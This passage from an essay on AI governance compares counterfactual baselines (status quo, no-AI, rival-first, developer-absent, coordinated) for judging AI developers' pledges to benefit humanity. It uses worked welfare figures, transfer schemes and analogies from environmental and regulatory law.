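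The condition about the claimant's own conduct prevents a developer from taking credit for averting a danger it helped create. In the earlier race example, where the developer's entry made the rival hurry, the developer could claim gains of only 20, 5 and 5 points if it won, instead of 50, 25 and 20.

This condition is hard to apply to a company that has been in the field for ten years and influenced its rivals' staff, methods and speed. Nobody knows what AI would look like today if OpenAI had never existed. A similar dispute arose when projects on an American river were up for re-licensing, and conservation groups wanted the baseline to be the river basin as it would have been without them. Aviation & Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010) recounts that the groups lost because the proper baseline was not such a "theoretical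 reconstruction". One compromise for AI would be to remove only what a company has done since it made its pledge. That would excuse anything it did earlier, but it would give evaluators a definite date and a shorter record to examine.

The last condition is that a developer must apply the same reasoning to its rivals as to itself. Suppose it argues that its AI benefits people because a worse company would otherwise have built it. That rival could probably make the same argument by naming a company worse than itself. If the developer denies that the rival's AI would then benefit humanity, it can't use the argument for its own AI either.

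An argument can pass the test even if only one developer can use it, provided that developer would accept it from any company with equally good evidence of safety. A surgeon can likewise defend an operation by pointing to her training and reject the same defence from a man who has none, as long as she would accept it from anybody with equal training. Evidence that every company can offer about itself, such as its founders' good intentions, therefore counts for little under the test, and the findings of outside evaluators count for more. The test fails when two companies would both gain from a low standard, because they will readily accept each other's arguments, so it would be better to ask the clerk and the farmer as well.

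Altman's prediction that most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today does fairly well on these tests. He named the baseline in advance, and nothing OpenAI does later can change what people's lives were like in April 2026. But his prediction covers only most people, and it would be hard to measure how meaningful their lives are. Amodei's suggestion that AI could be less dangerous overall than it would have been without Anthropic also has a definite baseline that leaves out the company's own conduct, but nobody can observe that world. The argument that a rival must not build AI first does worse, because the rival has changed from Google to authoritarian states, and how dangerous the rival is depends partly on how hard everyone else is racing.

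### Matching the baseline to the purpose

A claim can meet all four conditions and still use the wrong baseline for the question somebody is asking.

If the question is whether a developer kept a promise, the baseline should be the one that people hearing the promise could reasonably have understood. A promise to make people "better off" usually means better off than they were when it was made, unless the developer named another baseline at the time.

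A government choosing between options needs to compare what would happen under each, and today's world isn't one of the options. Under California environmental law, reviewers establish a baseline and separately analyse a "no action" alternative, in which the project doesn't go ahead, to compare with the other options. According to Aviation & Airport Development Law, people who propose projects often confuse the baseline with this alternative.

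Assigning responsibility requires another comparison. When a company spills oil or chemicals, American officials measure the damage against the condition the area would be in now without the spill. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on these rules, explains that this may differ from the condition before the spill because of lawful events for which nobody is liable. Suppose a river had 1,000 fish, lawful water use would have reduced them to 800, and 500 are left after a spill. The company is responsible for the loss of 300 fish, not 500.

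The excuse would be much harder to accept if the company said that another company had been about to spill the same oil. A developer that points to a reckless rival is making this kind of excuse, unless the rival's actions would themselves have been acceptable.

These purposes can give three different figures for the clerk, who is at 45 in the developer's world. He is 5 points below today's level, so a promise to make everyone better off than today has failed. A minister who can only choose between licensing the developer and leaving development to the rival would find the clerk 25 points better off with the developer. If nobody else would have built advanced AI, a court assessing his losses would start from 60 and find that the developer had left him 15 points worse off.

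### Requiring several baselines at once

People may not agree on one purpose or one forecast, so Whittington recommends using several baselines as standard practice. The future is uncertain, and people also disagree about property rights and the science, or for cultural and religious reasons. He thinks each side may need "their" baseline included before it will accept the analysis as legitimate. The Mercatus Center advises agencies that use more than one baseline to compare every option with each of them. A clerks' union and a developer could each submit a baseline, and an evaluator would publish the results for both.

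Using several baselines also makes gradual change easier to see. Suppose a factory would emit 120 tonnes of a pollutant without regulation, an existing cap holds it to 100, and an agency wants to lower the cap to 80. The new cap would remove 20 tonnes compared with the existing cap, and 40 compared with no regulation. Whittington would have the agency publish both comparisons in cases like this. An AI developer could likewise report how much risk its new model adds compared with the previous one, and how much the total risk has risen since a fixed year. Readers would then notice if many small increases had added up to a large one.

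A stricter rule would let a developer claim that everyone benefits only if everyone does better than under every baseline on an agreed list. If $Z$ is the list, outcome $x$ passes when

$$w_i(x) > \max_{z \in Z} w_i(z) \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

A developer that can choose its baseline afterwards can claim to benefit everyone by finding just one alternative world that is worse for everybody. Under this rule, the claim fails if even one person would be at least as well off in any one of the alternative worlds.

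Even a list of two baselines, today's world and the world without advanced AI, would be quite demanding. If an outcome has to be better than both, a developer can't take credit for growth that would have happened anyway, or call a decline a benefit just because it would otherwise have been steeper. Ruling out the second claim has a drawback, since slowing a decline can save many lives. An evaluator should therefore publish the result against each baseline, not only whether the outcome passed.

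Critics could also abuse the rule by adding better and better worlds until nothing could pass. The parties should therefore agree on the list beforehand, and anyone who proposes a world should have to explain who could have brought it about.

### "Benefits all of humanity" with each baseline

The table restates OpenAI's phrase for each baseline and applies it to the three groups. Its figures are the gains or losses of the shareholder, the clerk and the farmer, in that order. It also covers a transfer in which the shareholder gives up 20 points, with 15 going to the clerk and 5 to the farmer. This changes the developer's world from 90, 45 and 30 to 70, 60 and 35. The developer-absent row assumes that a rival with no competitor would have left them at 70, 40 and 25. The moralised row uses the modest principle that nobody should end up worse off because other people built advanced AI.

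| Baseline | The pledge | Developer's world | After the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | Everyone will be better off than today | +40, −5, +10 | +20, +10, +15 |
| No-AI | Everyone will be better off than if nobody had built advanced AI | +30, −15, −5 | +10, 0, 0 |
| Rival-first | Everyone will be better off than if a rival had built it first | +50, +25, +20 | +30, +40, +25 |
| Developer-absent | Everyone will be better off than if we had never taken part | +20, +5, +5 | 0, +20, +10 |
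| Coordinated | Everyone will be better off than if we had all agreed to go slower | +10, −20, −15 | −10, −5, −10 |
| Moralised | Nobody will be worse off because other people built advanced AI | +30, −15, −5 | +10, 0, 0 |

Without the transfer, the developer keeps only the rival-first and developer-absent pledges. With it, the developer keeps the status quo, rival-first and moralised pledges but breaks the developer-absent one, because the shareholder only breaks even against that baseline. No group is now worse off than in the no-AI world, but the clerk and the farmer are no better off, so everyone would gain from advanced AI only with a larger transfer. If the shareholder gave up 26 points, with 18 going to the clerk and 8 to the farmer, the shareholder would be at 64, the clerk at 63 and the farmer at 38, each 3 or 4 points above the no-AI world.

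The shareholder would then be 6 points worse off than if the developer had never taken part. No transfer can put everyone ahead of both the no-AI world and the developer-absent world, because just matching the higher of the two figures for each group (70, 60 and 35) would use all 165 points available.

Real transfers also cost money to administer, and taxes may discourage some production. The shareholder can give up 30 points before falling below the no-AI level of 60, and the other two need 20 between them. The scheme can therefore lose up to a third of those 30 points and still leave nobody worse off than without advanced AI. But if the shareholder could compensate the clerk and doesn't, the clerk stays at 45.

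Official appraisal can miss why such a payment matters. Leiserson explains in *Reforming regulation* that formal cost-benefit analysis treats transfers "as a wash", because one person's gain cancels another's loss. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of them, its analysis found only one economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs. The same method would show no benefit from the 20-point transfer, since the total stays at 165, and a net loss after counting the cost of running it. Yet the transfer determines whether the developer keeps its promise to the clerk. British officials are less likely to overlook this, because the Green Book requires them to consider how costs and benefits fall on different groups.

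The coordinated pledge cannot be kept however people share the gains, because the coordinated world has 190 points and the developer's world has 165. The shareholder could pay enough to bring the clerk up to 65 and the farmer up to 45, but would be left with 55, which is less than the shareholder would have without advanced AI. A developer that wanted to keep this version of the promise would have to help bring about the agreement, since no later payment could make up the 25-point difference.
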